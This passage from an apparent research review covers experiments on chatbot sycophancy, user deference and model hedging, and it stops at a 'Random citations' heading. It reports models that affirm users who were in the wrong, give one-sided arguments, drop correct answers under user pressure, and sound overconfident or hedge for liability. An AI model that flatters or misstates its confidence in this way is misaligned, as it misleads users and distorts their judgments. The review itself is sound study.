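Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models on requests for personal advice. These included OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, and models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen. The researchers then used another model to classify whether each reply explicitly affirmed what the user had done or planned to do.

| What the models read | Humans affirmed | Models affirmed, on average |
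|---|---|---|
| 3,027 general requests for advice | 39% | about 87% |
| 2,000 Reddit posts whose author the community had judged to be in the wrong | 0% | 51% |
| 6,560 statements about harmful acts, including lies and forgery | no comparison | 47% |

The researchers write that models affirmed users 49% more often than humans did. They appear to mean 49 percentage points, because their charts show each model's difference from the human rate. A relative increase of 49% over the human rate of 39% would put the models' rate at only 58%.

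The 87% and 47% figures also exclude replies that took no explicit position. For a typical model, only 885 of the replies to the 3,027 advice requests counted, so the models didn't affirm 87% of everyone who asked. The Reddit figure doesn't have this problem, and it is the most useful of the three because it shows how often models side with people who were in the wrong. Even if the models affirmed every user who was in the right, those users would be only about twice as likely to be affirmed as users who were in the wrong.

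Most of these models are now old, but newer ones don't seem to flatter less. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent 60 messages to GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 and 54 other models from eight companies. Each message described a decision, such as how much money to share with a stranger, and said which way the user was leaning. Every model gave more arguments for that leaning than against it. The earliest models were somewhat less one-sided than later ones, and one-sidedness has risen slightly since 2024, though the rise isn't statistically significant. The comparison ends in spring 2026.

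*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) measured several kinds of sycophancy in GPT-5.4-mini, a small model from 2026. Without special instructions, the model agreed with users' stated opinions 72% to 80% of the time on three sets of two-option questions, where a neutral model would average 50%. The researchers also gave it 1,591 pairs of posts describing the same conflict from opposite sides. In 25% of the pairs, it told both narrators that they weren't at fault.

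### What flattering replies do to people in a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people to test whether this agreement changes how people see their own conflicts. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel and read a single reply. The quarrels came from Reddit posts in which the community had blamed the poster but GPT-4o had taken the poster's side. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a model for eight rounds. In each experiment, some participants got replies that endorsed their actions, and the others got replies that disapproved of those actions. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they were in the right and how willing they were to make amends.

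| Experiment | Participants | Effect of flattery on feeling in the right | Effect of flattery on willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or machine-like tone (2a) | 804 | +2.07 points (62%) | −1.34 points (28%) |
| Imagined quarrel, human or AI label (2b) | 801 | +1.55 points (43%) | −1.04 points (21%) |
| Own past conflict, live chat (3) | 800 | +1.03 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

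Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict. About 75% of those who had received a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received a flattering one. An exploratory analysis suggests that this was partly because the flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own conflicts than when they imagined being in one. People who took part in a quarrel can compare the chatbot's opinion with their own memories, which they can't do when all they have is a short description. But the live chat is probably the better guide to ordinary use, because the flattering model endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do.

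None of the three experiments had a neutral group. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies but found that people often read them as approval. The figures therefore compare endorsement with disapproval, and part of each difference may arise because criticism made people less sure of themselves. A person who would have rated themselves 5 without any advice might say 5.5 after flattery and 4.5 after criticism. The gap would be one point, the same as if flattery alone had raised the rating from 5 to 6. The live chat experiment also had no verdict on who was at fault. Some participants may well have been in the right, so those who followed the flattering model were not necessarily misled.

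Even so, participants preferred the flattering models. They rated these models' replies 9% to 15% higher for quality, reported 6% to 9% more trust in the models, and in two of the experiments were 13% more likely to say they would return with a similar question.

The first experiment also compared warm, informal replies with neutral, machine-like ones, which could show whether impersonal wording gives advice more influence. Tone had no significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. A machine-like tone therefore doesn't seem to be necessary for flattery to work, although an experiment of this size could have missed a small effect.

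### Perceived objectivity and influence

The second experiment varied whether the adviser was labeled an AI or a human, and also measured how objective participants thought the adviser was. Participants trusted the supposed AI less than the supposed human but were about equally influenced by both. They rated the supposed human's replies 0.64 points higher for quality and were 0.67 points more willing to return to that adviser.

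Flattery had a larger effect on participants who thought their adviser was more objective, whichever label they had seen. For each additional unit of perceived objectivity, flattery's effect was 0.72 points higher on feeling in the right and 0.52 points lower on willingness to make amends. For example, if flattery made someone with an average view of the adviser feel 1.5 points more in the right, it would add about 2.2 points for someone whose objectivity rating was one unit higher.

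This is the most direct evidence from these experiments that perceived objectivity increases deference, but it has the same weakness as the German sunscreen experiment. The researchers measured perceived objectivity and didn't randomly assign it, so deferring to the adviser could have made participants see it as more objective.

For example, a woman reads a flattering reply, becomes convinced that she was in the right, and rates the adviser as objective because she agrees with it. A man reads a critical reply, accepts that he was wrong, and rates the adviser as objective for the same reason. Among people who gave high ratings, those who read flattering replies would then feel much more in the right than those who read critical ones. The data would look the same as if perceived objectivity had made the advice more influential, even if it had no effect.

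The researchers assigned the labels at random, and the labels had no significant effect on influence. But this is a weak test of perceived objectivity, because people don't necessarily see an AI as more objective than a person. In the sunscreen experiment, participants rated the scientist as more objective than the AI.

Participants' descriptions of the models show how poorly they could judge impartiality. They often called the flattering models "objective", "fair" or "honest", and used "objective" about as often for them as for the critical models. One reason may be the general belief that a computer has no feelings to distort its judgment, although a program without feelings can still have a strong tendency to agree. The Star's *Seeking a sounding board* (2026) quotes a user who said that a chatbot's advice was based on "analysis and data, not human emotions".

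### Agreement and perceived bias in politics

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, tested the reverse explanation directly, by randomly assigning people to agreeable or disagreeable chatbots and asking how biased they were. The 3,285 participants discussed gun control, abortion, immigration or universal healthcare. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, describes the three experiments:

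- In the first, 1,083 people talked to GPT-4o. One group's chatbot validated their views on gun control, another's questioned them, and a third had no special instructions. A control group talked about cats and dogs.
- In the second, 1,019 people did the same with GPT-5 and the other three topics.
- In the third, 1,183 people talked to GPT-5, Claude or Gemini. The researchers separated chatbots that presented facts from chatbots that only validated or disagreed.

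People saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. Because the chatbots were assigned at random, differences between the participants can't explain this, so agreement itself made a chatbot seem more impartial. This makes the reverse explanation of the objectivity result from the quarrel experiments more plausible, but doesn't prove it.

The researchers had instructed one kind of chatbot to support the user and the other to challenge them, so an outside observer would have called both one-sided. Participants noticed the bias only when it went against them. In the quarrel experiments, by contrast, people described flattering and critical models as objective about equally often. People may be quicker to suspect bias when a chatbot opposes their politics than when it criticizes how they treated a friend, which can sound like fair advice. Frame's experience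 is closer to the quarrel experiments, because ChatGPT sided with his friends and he still called it objective.

The agreeable chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. They also made people more likely to rate themselves as better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. The disagreeable chatbots made attitudes less extreme and less certain, even though people thought these chatbots were highly biased. A chatbot therefore doesn't have to seem impartial to influence someone. The experiments can't show whether the disagreeable chatbots would have had more influence if people had trusted their neutrality.

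In the third experiment, agreeable chatbots changed attitudes mainly by presenting one-sided facts, while validation mostly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation. A user who learns to ignore compliments would therefore still be exposed to the one-sided facts.

These effects came from chatbots instructed to agree or disagree. Conlon and Schwardmann note that the standard models in the same research had no effect on political attitudes. The results show the effects that strong sycophancy can have, but they aren't evidence that an ordinary chatbot makes its users more extreme.

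### Accuracy under pressure and trust

If people take agreement as a sign of impartiality, a model that corrects them may lose their trust. Naveed and Fain tested this with four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. They instructed one, which they called "objective", to put accuracy ahead of agreement. They told two others to be sycophantic to different degrees and gave the fourth no such instructions. The label "objective" refers to the version's instructions, not to how users saw it.

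The first test of these versions involved no human participants. The model answered a factual question, and a simulated user then repeatedly argued for a different answer. The accuracy-first version ended with the correct answer 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version and 8.7% for the most sycophantic one. On a separate set of general knowledge questions, asked without this pressure, all four versions scored between 53% and 54.3%. The instructions therefore changed how well the model resisted pressure without changing its general knowledge.

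In a second test, 200 people each talked with one of the versions about content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. Participants rated the accuracy-first version lower than the ordinary version for trust (3.73 against 4.26 out of 5) and satisfaction (3.76 against 4.41). They also found it less respectful than the other three versions, although it was instructed to be respectful.

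This doesn't show that people prefer wrong answers, because the participants never saw the factual test and discussed policy questions that don't have a single correct answer. The instructions also changed both the model's manner and its willingness to disagree, so participants may have disliked its blunt tone. A more tactful version might have stayed accurate without losing their trust.

The lower ratings had little visible effect on influence. People changed their opinion in about 37% of discussions, with no significant difference between the versions. They lost confidence more often after talking to the accuracy-first version (13.9% of discussions) than after the ordinary one (3.6%). However, the overall difference between the four versions fell just short of significance after the researchers corrected for multiple tests. With about 50 people per version, the experiment could have missed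 moderate effects.

In a third test, another 198 people wrote complaint emails and revised them with feedback from one of the versions. The quality of the final emails didn't differ significantly between versions, so a less agreeable model again did no detectable harm. The emails may have been too easy to write for the quality of the feedback to matter.

The ordinary version received about the same ratings as the two sycophantic ones. Conlon and Schwardmann similarly found that people rated an extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than an ordinary one, but by less than 0.1 points on a 5-point scale. These results and the quarrel experiments suggest that people dislike criticism more than they want extra flattery. Ordinary models already agree so often that more agreement doesn't increase approval.

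### Three weeks of use

It takes more than one conversation to show whether sycophancy changes what people ask for later. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues ran a three-week study with a census-matched sample of Americans. They assigned each participant to a chatbot that affirmed them, one that challenged them, or a balanced one that did neither.

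In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng and colleagues analysed 95,405 messages from 1,015 of these participants and counted oracle requests, in which the user leaves the judgment to the chatbot. These requests made up 5.4% of messages to the affirming chatbot, 5.5% to the challenging one and 4.4% to the balanced one. The difference is statistically significant but amounts to only about ten extra requests per 1,000 messages.

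The challenging chatbot had the same effect, so flattery alone can't explain the increase. Both chatbots took a position on the user's views. Their replies more often supplied a verdict or an interpretation, and people may have learned to expect one. People increasingly asked the affirming chatbot for interpretations of themselves and others, and increasingly asked the challenging one whether something was right or wrong.

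In the affirming group, the share of these requests rose significantly over the three weeks (a correlation of 0.62 with time). The rises in the challenging group (0.55) and the balanced group (0.40) weren't significant. These correlations are so close that the groups may not have differed in how steadily the requests increased. The gap in the overall rates is firmer evidence of a difference between them, but it shows only that people gave the chatbot more chances to influence them, not that they deferred to it more.

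### Decisions that moved away from the user's leaning

Conlon and Schwardmann set out to measure whether sycophantic advice distorts actual choices, and got a result that few experts expected. Their 1,510 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30. Some had a correct answer, such as working out a tax bill. Others depended on preferences or moral views, such as how much of $3 to send to a stranger. Most of them involved real money. Each decision had these steps:

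1. The participant read the problem and said which way they were leaning.
2. The researchers randomly assigned them to no conversation, a conversation with an ordinary chatbot, or one with a chatbot that had instructions to make them feel confident in their leaning. The chatbots ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2.
3. The conversations lasted up to four minutes, and the participant's opening message normally told the chatbot which way they were leaning.
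4. The participant made a final decision.

The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, and on average 62% of its arguments supported the participant's leaning. For the extra-sycophantic version, the figure was 77%.

The researchers then measured polarization, which they defined as the difference between the average choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions. Without a conversation, the gap was 1.03 standard deviations. The ordinary chatbot reduced it by 0.22, or about a fifth. If people who leaned toward generosity would normally send a stranger $1 more than people who leaned the other way, a reduction of that size would shrink the gap to about 79 cents.

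The gap shrank in 25 of the 30 decisions, and the only increase that came close to significance was in how much people would pay for coffee. Moral decisions didn't differ significantly from the others. Of 249 researchers who made predictions about the result, 82% expected the chatbot to widen the gap.

Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that even a biased adviser can mention something the person hadn't considered. Someone leaning toward one option has probably already thought of the main reasons for it, so three more may add little, while one argument against it could change their mind. The ordinary chatbot reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations in decisions with a correct answer, which supports this explanation.

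The researchers' evidence is weaker for decisions without a correct answer. People became more certain that they had chosen well, which the researchers take as a sign that the chatbot was informative. But the extra-sycophantic version increased certainty even more while reducing errors less, so greater certainty can come from flattery as well as from useful information.

The extra-sycophantic chatbot had no significant effect on the gap compared with no conversation. The added flattery cancelled most of the ordinary chatbot's benefit. As in the experiments on quarrels and politics, a more agreeable model left people closer to where they started or pushed them further in the direction they already leaned.

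Much of the apparent conflict comes from the experiments' different comparisons. Conlon and Schwardmann compared a chatbot with no chatbot, so their result includes the effect of everything useful in the conversation. Cheng and colleagues compared an approving chatbot with a disapproving one, which isolates the effect of taking sides. An ordinary conversation might also have left their participants less sure of themselves than no conversation, but the experiments had no group that could test this.

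The tasks differ too. A chatbot can work out a good deal about a lottery or a tax bill from the description, and the participant has no private information about it. When a user asks about a quarrel, the chatbot has only that user's account, so it can add less. People also have more to lose by admitting that they treated a friend badly than by changing how much they invest.

The outcomes aren't equivalent either, and neither moving away from an initial leaning nor feeling more in the right shows by itself whether a person's judgment has improved. The error measure avoids this problem, but only for decisions with a correct answer. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may do more harm in matters closer to a person's identity, citing the research on quarrels and politics as possible examples.

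The study is strong evidence that a sycophantic chatbot doesn't always make its users' decisions worse. It is weaker evidence about someone who asks whether they were rude to a friend. The chatbot may offer that person a useful argument they hadn't thought of, but only if they have told it enough of the friend's side of the story.

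## Experiments on hedging and expressed uncertainty

A hedge, such as "probably" or "I'm not sure", is the closest thing in a chatbot's answer to an instrument's stated margin of error. If chatbots hedged mainly when they were likely to be wrong, readers would know which answers to check.

### Why models learn to sound sure

In preference training, raters usually compare two answers and pick the one they prefer. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that they penalise expressed uncertainty, and often choose a confident but slightly wrong answer over an accurate, hedged one. Raters who don't know the subject can judge how complete and confident an answer sounds, but not whether it is right.

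The Brier score penalises a model for expressing more confidence than its success rate justifies. But if raters prefer the more confident wording in 70% of comparisons, whether or not the answer is right, training on their preferences pushes the model toward sounding certain every time.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) found that publicly available models seldom expressed uncertainty, even when their answers were wrong. When the researchers asked models to state their confidence, an average of 47% of the confident answers were wrong. The researchers attributed the problem partly to raters' bias against text that expresses uncertainty. The error rate comes from models that are now old, but training on such ratings still discourages models from expressing uncertainty.

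### Whether hedges match a model's confidence

To check whether a hedge is justified, researchers need a measure of the model's confidence that doesn't depend on its wording. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, asked each question several more times and calculated the share of new answers that didn't contradict the original. If eight out of ten were compatible with it, the model's confidence was 0.8. They then averaged this figure over all the sentences in which a model used a particular hedge:

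Confidence behind a hedge = average confidence of the sentences containing it

This is a lenient test. A model that consistently wrote "perhaps" only when its confidence was about 0.9 would pass, even though that is an odd use of the word, because a regular user could learn what it meant.

The researchers tested 13 models on 11 sets of questions. Within one set, a model's average confidence when using a hedge predicted its confidence in new sentences with that hedge fairly well, with average errors of 0.08 to 0.16 depending on the model. When the researchers applied the averages to a different set, the errors rose to between 0.12 and 0.29.

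Different hedges also stood for similar levels of confidence. For GPT-5, the standard deviation of confidence across hedges was about 16% of the average. If that average were 0.70, most hedges would stand for confidence between about 0.59 and 0.81, although confidence in individual answers generally ranged from 0 to 1.

Most models' hedges ranked in a similar order from one set of questions to another. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average correlation between rankings was 0.86. But these rankings included the absence of a hedge as a marker. When Liu and Cohan left it out, the correlation fell to 0.39, and for Qwen3-32B it fell from 0.88 to 0.27. So whether these models hedged at all was informative, but the choice between "perhaps" and "likely" was much less so. One small model, Qwen3-1.7B, was an exception.

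A weakness of this measure of confidence is that a model that gives the same false date ten times would count as fully confident. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, instead compared hedges with correctness. They collected people's ratings of how confident hedged sentences sounded, trained a small program to predict the ratings, and applied it to models' answers. Their score is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer sounds more confident than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% is no better than a coin toss.

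With no added instructions, GPT-5-mini scored 54% and 57% on two sets of factual questions. It scored 76% on a harder set, possibly because refusals to answer counted as zero confidence. Telling the model to hedge when unsure raised the scores to 60%, 67% and 81%. Users who don't give this instruction therefore get less useful hedges than the model could produce.

### Whether probability words have their usual meaning

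A model could hedge when it should and still choose misleading words. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models simulated forecasts, each consisting of 100 estimates of an event's probability. The models had to choose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and another for how certain the forecast was. If all the estimates are close to 8%, for example, the event is unlikely but the forecast is fairly certain.

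GPT-5.4 used the likelihood phrases much as experts do. Its choices differed from the experts' reference values by 8 percentage points on average, compared with 24 to 41 points for the other models. All the models tended to overstate how likely events were.

No model scored above 0.40 out of 1 on the phrases for certainty, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.37. The models mostly chose "somewhat certain" or "somewhat uncertain", whatever the spread of the estimates. Stating the relevant statistics in the prompt didn't help, so the models seem to have trouble choosing the words rather than doing the arithmetic.

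These scores may be too harsh. By the standard formula, even the widest simulated forecasts had a standard deviation of only about 7 percentage points, so a careful person might also avoid "completely uncertain". But the main score penalized models for leaving phrases unused. When the researchers instead scored models against the variance of each forecast, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57.

The experiment also gave GPT-5.4 the probabilities to summarise, which a chatbot hedging its own answer doesn't have. GPT-5.4's success therefore shows that it uses "very likely" in the conventional sense, but not that it applies the phrase to answers that are very likely to be correct.

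### Hedges that don't report doubt

Language models hedge for different reasons. "I'm not sure the museum opens on Mondays" expresses doubt about a fact. "You may have been a little harsh" can be a tactful way to tell someone they were harsh, even though the model might reach the same verdict every time. "I can't be certain, so please see a doctor" may mainly serve to protect the developer from blame. Readers who take all three as signs of doubt will underestimate the model's confidence in the last two answers.

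Cerda-Mardini and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't separate poor calibration from socially appropriate caution. They cite Jackson and colleagues, who found that models were less likely to explain a probability in words when the scenario was severe or the user sounded anxious. A user's anxiety doesn't change the probability, so the models were responding at least partly to tone. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) also describes models' expressions of uncertainty as heavily influenced by the conversation and the subject.

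Repeating the question can help separate hedges that report doubt from hedges that serve some other purpose. If a model gives the same answer ten times and hedges it every time, the hedge probably isn't reporting doubt, though the answer may still be wrong.

Readers have good reason to take hedges as signs of doubt, since people often hedge when they are unsure. In *The Metacognitive Sensitivity of Verbal Expressions of Confidence in a Perceptual Decision*, phrases such as "very likely" distinguished people's right choices from their wrong ones more reliably than the percentages they gave for their confidence. Chatbots' hedges are less reliable than people's, so reading them the same way works less well.

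### The gap between a model's confidence and the reader's

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared models' confidence in their answers with readers' confidence in those answers. Each of the 301 participants saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The answers came from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o. The researchers measured a model's confidence by the probabilities it assigned to possible answers, which users don't normally see.

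Participants were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones when they saw the models' ordinary explanations. When a right answer was compared with a wrong one, the models' hidden probabilities were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time, while participants' estimates were higher for it only 59% to 60% of the time. Participants also overestimated the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

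In a second experiment, the researchers had the models write explanations that sounded unsure, somewhat sure or sure. Participants were more confident in an answer when its explanation sounded surer, and also when it was longer. For GPT-3.5, the typical long explanation had 115 words, the short one had 34, and the shortest version gave only the answer and a statement of confidence. The extra length didn't help participants judge the answers. Their estimates separated right answers from wrong ones 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with the shortest version, which isn't a meaningful difference.

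The researchers then estimated what would happen if the wording always matched the model's confidence. They kept only the ratings where the two matched, such as those where participants had seen an unsure explanation of an answer to which the model gave a low probability. In these ratings, participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and their estimates were closer to the models' actual accuracy.

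However, participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Most participants lacked the specialist knowledge to find a better answer, so knowing that an answer was doubtful didn't help them replace it. They might have done better if they could have looked things up.

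### First-person and impersonal hedges

An early experiment on hedging let participants look things up. In September 2023, researchers gave 404 Americans eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions of the kind a patient might type into a search engine. Most participants saw answers from an AI system that was right on exactly half of the questions. In one group, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems...". In a second group, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems...". A third group saw answers without hedges, and a fourth saw no AI answers.

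| Group | Agreed with the AI's answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement and increased accuracy compared with no hedges. Impersonal hedges produced smaller changes that were not significant. But the two hedged groups didn't differ significantly from each other on either measure, so the experiment is weak evidence that first-person wording works better.

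An exploratory analysis tested for calibrated reliance by separating the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. Because the questions had only two options, the accuracy figures also show how often people followed the AI.

| Answers participants saw | Followed when right | Followed when wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-person group, no hedge | 92% | 56% | 36 points |
| First-person group, hedge | 89% | 48% | 41 points |
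| Impersonal group, no hedge | 95% | 67% | 28 points |
| Impersonal group, hedge | 83% | 52% | 31 points |

The gap widened slightly in both groups, even though the researchers had assigned the hedges at random and a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong. This was probably because the hedges prompted people to check. In the first-person group, participants reported searching the internet themselves for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others.

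Random hedges still do harm when they make people reject right answers. Based on the figures in the table, an impersonal hedge would improve overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than about 43% of the time, and a first-person hedge only if it were wrong more than about 26% of the time. The AI in this experiment was wrong half the time, so random hedging looked more useful than it would be with a more accurate system.

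The wording also affected how participants explained the uncertainty. Those who saw impersonal hedges more often thought that the AI had found conflicting information or that the question was hard (51.5%, compared with 41.3% of those who saw first-person hedges). Those who saw first-person hedges more often blamed the AI's own limitations (20.7%, compared with 7.4%), and they were less willing to use the system again. Impersonal hedges may therefore preserve the impression that the AI is a capable instrument reporting on a difficult subject. A few participants in the two groups suspected that the hedges were meant to avoid liability or to make the system seem thoughtful.

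### Levels of doubt and different languages

People respond to fine differences between phrases. *Relying on the Unreliable* reports how often people relied on an answer, depending on how it was introduced:

| Introduction to the answer | Relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "While there is some uncertainty, I would guess" | 16% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
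| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgments per phrase. Small differences between phrases may be due to chance, but the overall range is far too large for that. Yet Liu and Cohan found that models' own hedges correspond to very similar levels of confidence. A reader could therefore accept one answer and reject another because of wording that has little to do with the model's confidence.

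Expressing more uncertainty doesn't always help users. Xu, Song and Lee had 156 people play Codenames, a word-guessing game, with help from a simulated language model that expressed low, medium or high uncertainty. Medium uncertainty produced the most trust and satisfaction and the best performance, regardless of how accurate the help was. Developers who add moderate hedging may therefore increase users' trust even when the help is inaccurate.

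A hedge can also mean different things in different languages. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that models were overconfident in all five languages it covered, but hedged more in Japanese than in English. In a study of bilingual readers, reliance was high in every language, though it varied between them. If readers of one language treat hedges as ordinary politeness, more hedging may not make them more careful. The American results may therefore not apply elsewhere.

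### Whether hedging makes a source seem more objective

A hedge could make people rely less on the answer that contains it, as it did in the medical experiment. But it could also make the source seem so careful that people trust its other answers more. Someone who has seen a chatbot express doubt about a museum's opening hours might assume that it would also express doubt about a quarrel with a friend.

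The medical experiment allows a rough test of this second effect, because participants in the hedged groups also saw answers without hedges. If hedging made the AI seem scrupulous, these participants should have followed its plain answers more often than participants whose AI never hedged. Participants agreed with 79.5% of the plain answers in the first-person group, 84.7% in the impersonal group and 80.9% in the group that saw no hedges. The hedged groups also had no higher average confidence in the AI's plain answers. The estimates are too imprecise to exclude a modest effect, and the researchers didn't test this comparison.

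The Codenames result fits the idea better, since people trusted an assistant that expressed moderate uncertainty more than a confident one. But they also performed better with it, so they may have trusted it because it helped them. The experiment compared overall trust in assistants with different levels of uncertainty, and did not measure trust in the unhedged answers of an assistant that sometimes hedges.

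A small Danish experiment suggests that people can find a source that hedges more honest and still follow it less. Its 24 participants answered trivia questions with a chatbot that sounded certain or uncertain and called itself "I" or "the system". They rated the uncertain chatbot higher for integrity when it used "I" than when it used "the system". But they were more likely to prefer Google over the uncertain "I" version than over the certain "system" version.

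In another experiment, which used four-option questions, hesitant answers didn't make people more accurate. The researchers suggested that hedging might have sounded like intellectual humility and made the AI more persuasive, but they hadn't measured this.

Vague wording can increase trust without expressing doubt. In *Hide or Highlight*, Do and Geyer (2025) showed 148 people AI-written answers containing doubtful details. Making these details vaguer, for example by replacing "moving to Paris in 1950" with "moving to another country in the 1950s", led to more trust than highlighting them. Removing them had a similar effect. The extra trust may be deserved because vaguer statements are more likely to be true, but readers can't see that the model had produced a wrong detail.

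None of these experiments measured perceived objectivity, and ratings of integrity or trust don't capture it. To test how hedging, perceived objectivity and deference are related, an experimenter could randomly add hedges to some of a chatbot's answers, ask people how impartial it seemed, and then measure how often they followed its other answers when those were wrong. The experiments also used trivia, games and factual questions, so they don't show whether "I could be mistaken" makes a chatbot's verdict on someone's quarrel seem fairer.

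### Confidence that shifts with the user's opinion

A user's opinion is evidence, so it can legitimately change a model's confidence. *BASIL* (2025) describes a way to separate this effect from sycophancy. The researchers record the model's stated uncertainty with no opinion in the prompt, then with an opinion from an unnamed outsider, and then with the user's opinion. If the model moves further toward a view when the user holds it than when the outsider does, the evidence alone can't easily explain the difference.

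Suppose a model gives a claim a 20% chance of being true, and the user then says it is true. If people like this user are right 60% of the time on such questions, the likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5. The odds rise from 0.25 to 0.375, or a probability of about 27%. If the model now answers "it could go either way", which implies a probability of about 50%, it has moved about 23 points too far.

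*It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) measured how often models changed their answers when the user objected. On questions about medicine, economics and business, the models generally switched more often when they had been uncertain initially. The researchers attribute a switch to pure sycophancy only if the model was completely certain beforehand, and conclude that earlier tests overestimated sycophancy by counting every switch as sycophancy.

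Their correction may go too far and undercount sycophancy. A model's uncertainty justifies expressing doubt, but not necessarily adopting the user's answer. If the model would have shifted less toward the same opinion from a stranger, part of the switch is still sycophancy. The study also counted changed answers rather than changes in wording, and *BASIL* concerns stated uncertainty in general, so neither isolates how often everyday hedges such as "perhaps" appear when a user voices an opinion.

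Hedges that soften disagreement would be especially misleading. In a hypothetical group of 100 users who each state a belief, 60 are right and 40 are wrong. A chatbot agrees, without hedging, with all 60 and with 20 of the 40 who are wrong. It corrects the other 20, starting each correction with "I could be mistaken, but". All 20 hedged replies are right, compared with 60 of the 80 unhedged ones (75%). A reader who treated the hedge as a margin of error would distrust the most reliable replies.

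Asking a question from opposing sides in separate conversations can show whether a chatbot tends to agree with the user. It can also show why the chatbot hedges. If a hedge appears only when the chatbot disagrees with the user, it is probably there to soften the disagreement.

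## Trials that change the model's answers

Ordinary hedges don't reliably show which answers are wrong. Developers can also add sources to an answer, mark its doubtful parts, have the chatbot ask the user questions first, or retrain the model. Such a change improves reliance if people follow fewer wrong answers without rejecting more of the right ones. Several trials measured only trust or satisfaction, so they can't show whether reliance improved.

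### Explanations and sources

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 Americans difficult yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each participant saw eight answers from an AI called Theta, four right and four wrong. Some answers were a bare yes or no, while others came with an explanation, links to three sources, or both.

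| What came with the answer | Followed when right | Followed when wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points |

When nothing was added to the model's answers, people followed the wrong ones more often than the right ones. The researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot test got wrong, so the wrong answers tended to sound more plausible.

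Adding sources to the model's answers made people follow wrong answers less often, by 10 points, and right answers more often, by 6 points. The increase for right answers wasn't statistically significant on its own, but the difference between the two effects was. Adding explanations made people follow both right and wrong answers more often.

Chatbots usually explain their answers, so the most practical comparison is between an explanation alone and an explanation with sources. Adding sources reduced reliance on wrong answers by about 6 points and slightly increased reliance on right ones.

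The best format also depends on how often the model is right. Half of Theta's answers in this experiment were wrong, and participants got 52.6% of questions right with sources alone and 47.7% with explanations alone. If Theta had been right 90% of the time and people had reacted in the same way, they would have got 69.2% right with sources alone, 72.1% with explanations alone and 74.2% with both. Explanations alone would do better than sources alone once the model was right more than about 75% of the time, because they lead people to accept its many right answers.

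People opened at least one source for only about a quarter of the answers that included any. Those who did could catch mistakes, and 45 participants wrote that they had rejected an answer because the sources contradicted it. The sources came from Perplexity, an AI search engine, and were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Irrelevant sources couldn't have exposed a wrong answer this way.

Even with sources alone, people followed about two-thirds of the wrong answers. When Theta was wrong, sources also raised people's average confidence in their final answers from 4.92 to 5.43 on a 7-point scale. Some of this confidence was justified, since more people had corrected the mistake, but most of the final answers were still wrong.

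Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and none of those for right answers did, so a contradiction indicated a wrong answer. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share roughly half. People followed the answers with contradictory explanations less often than wrong answers with consistent explanations or no explanation. But Kim and colleagues didn't add the contradictions deliberately, and three questions are too few to rule out other reasons for doubting those answers. Kim and colleagues suggest that chatbots could highlight contradictions, though they didn't test this.

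### Random citations

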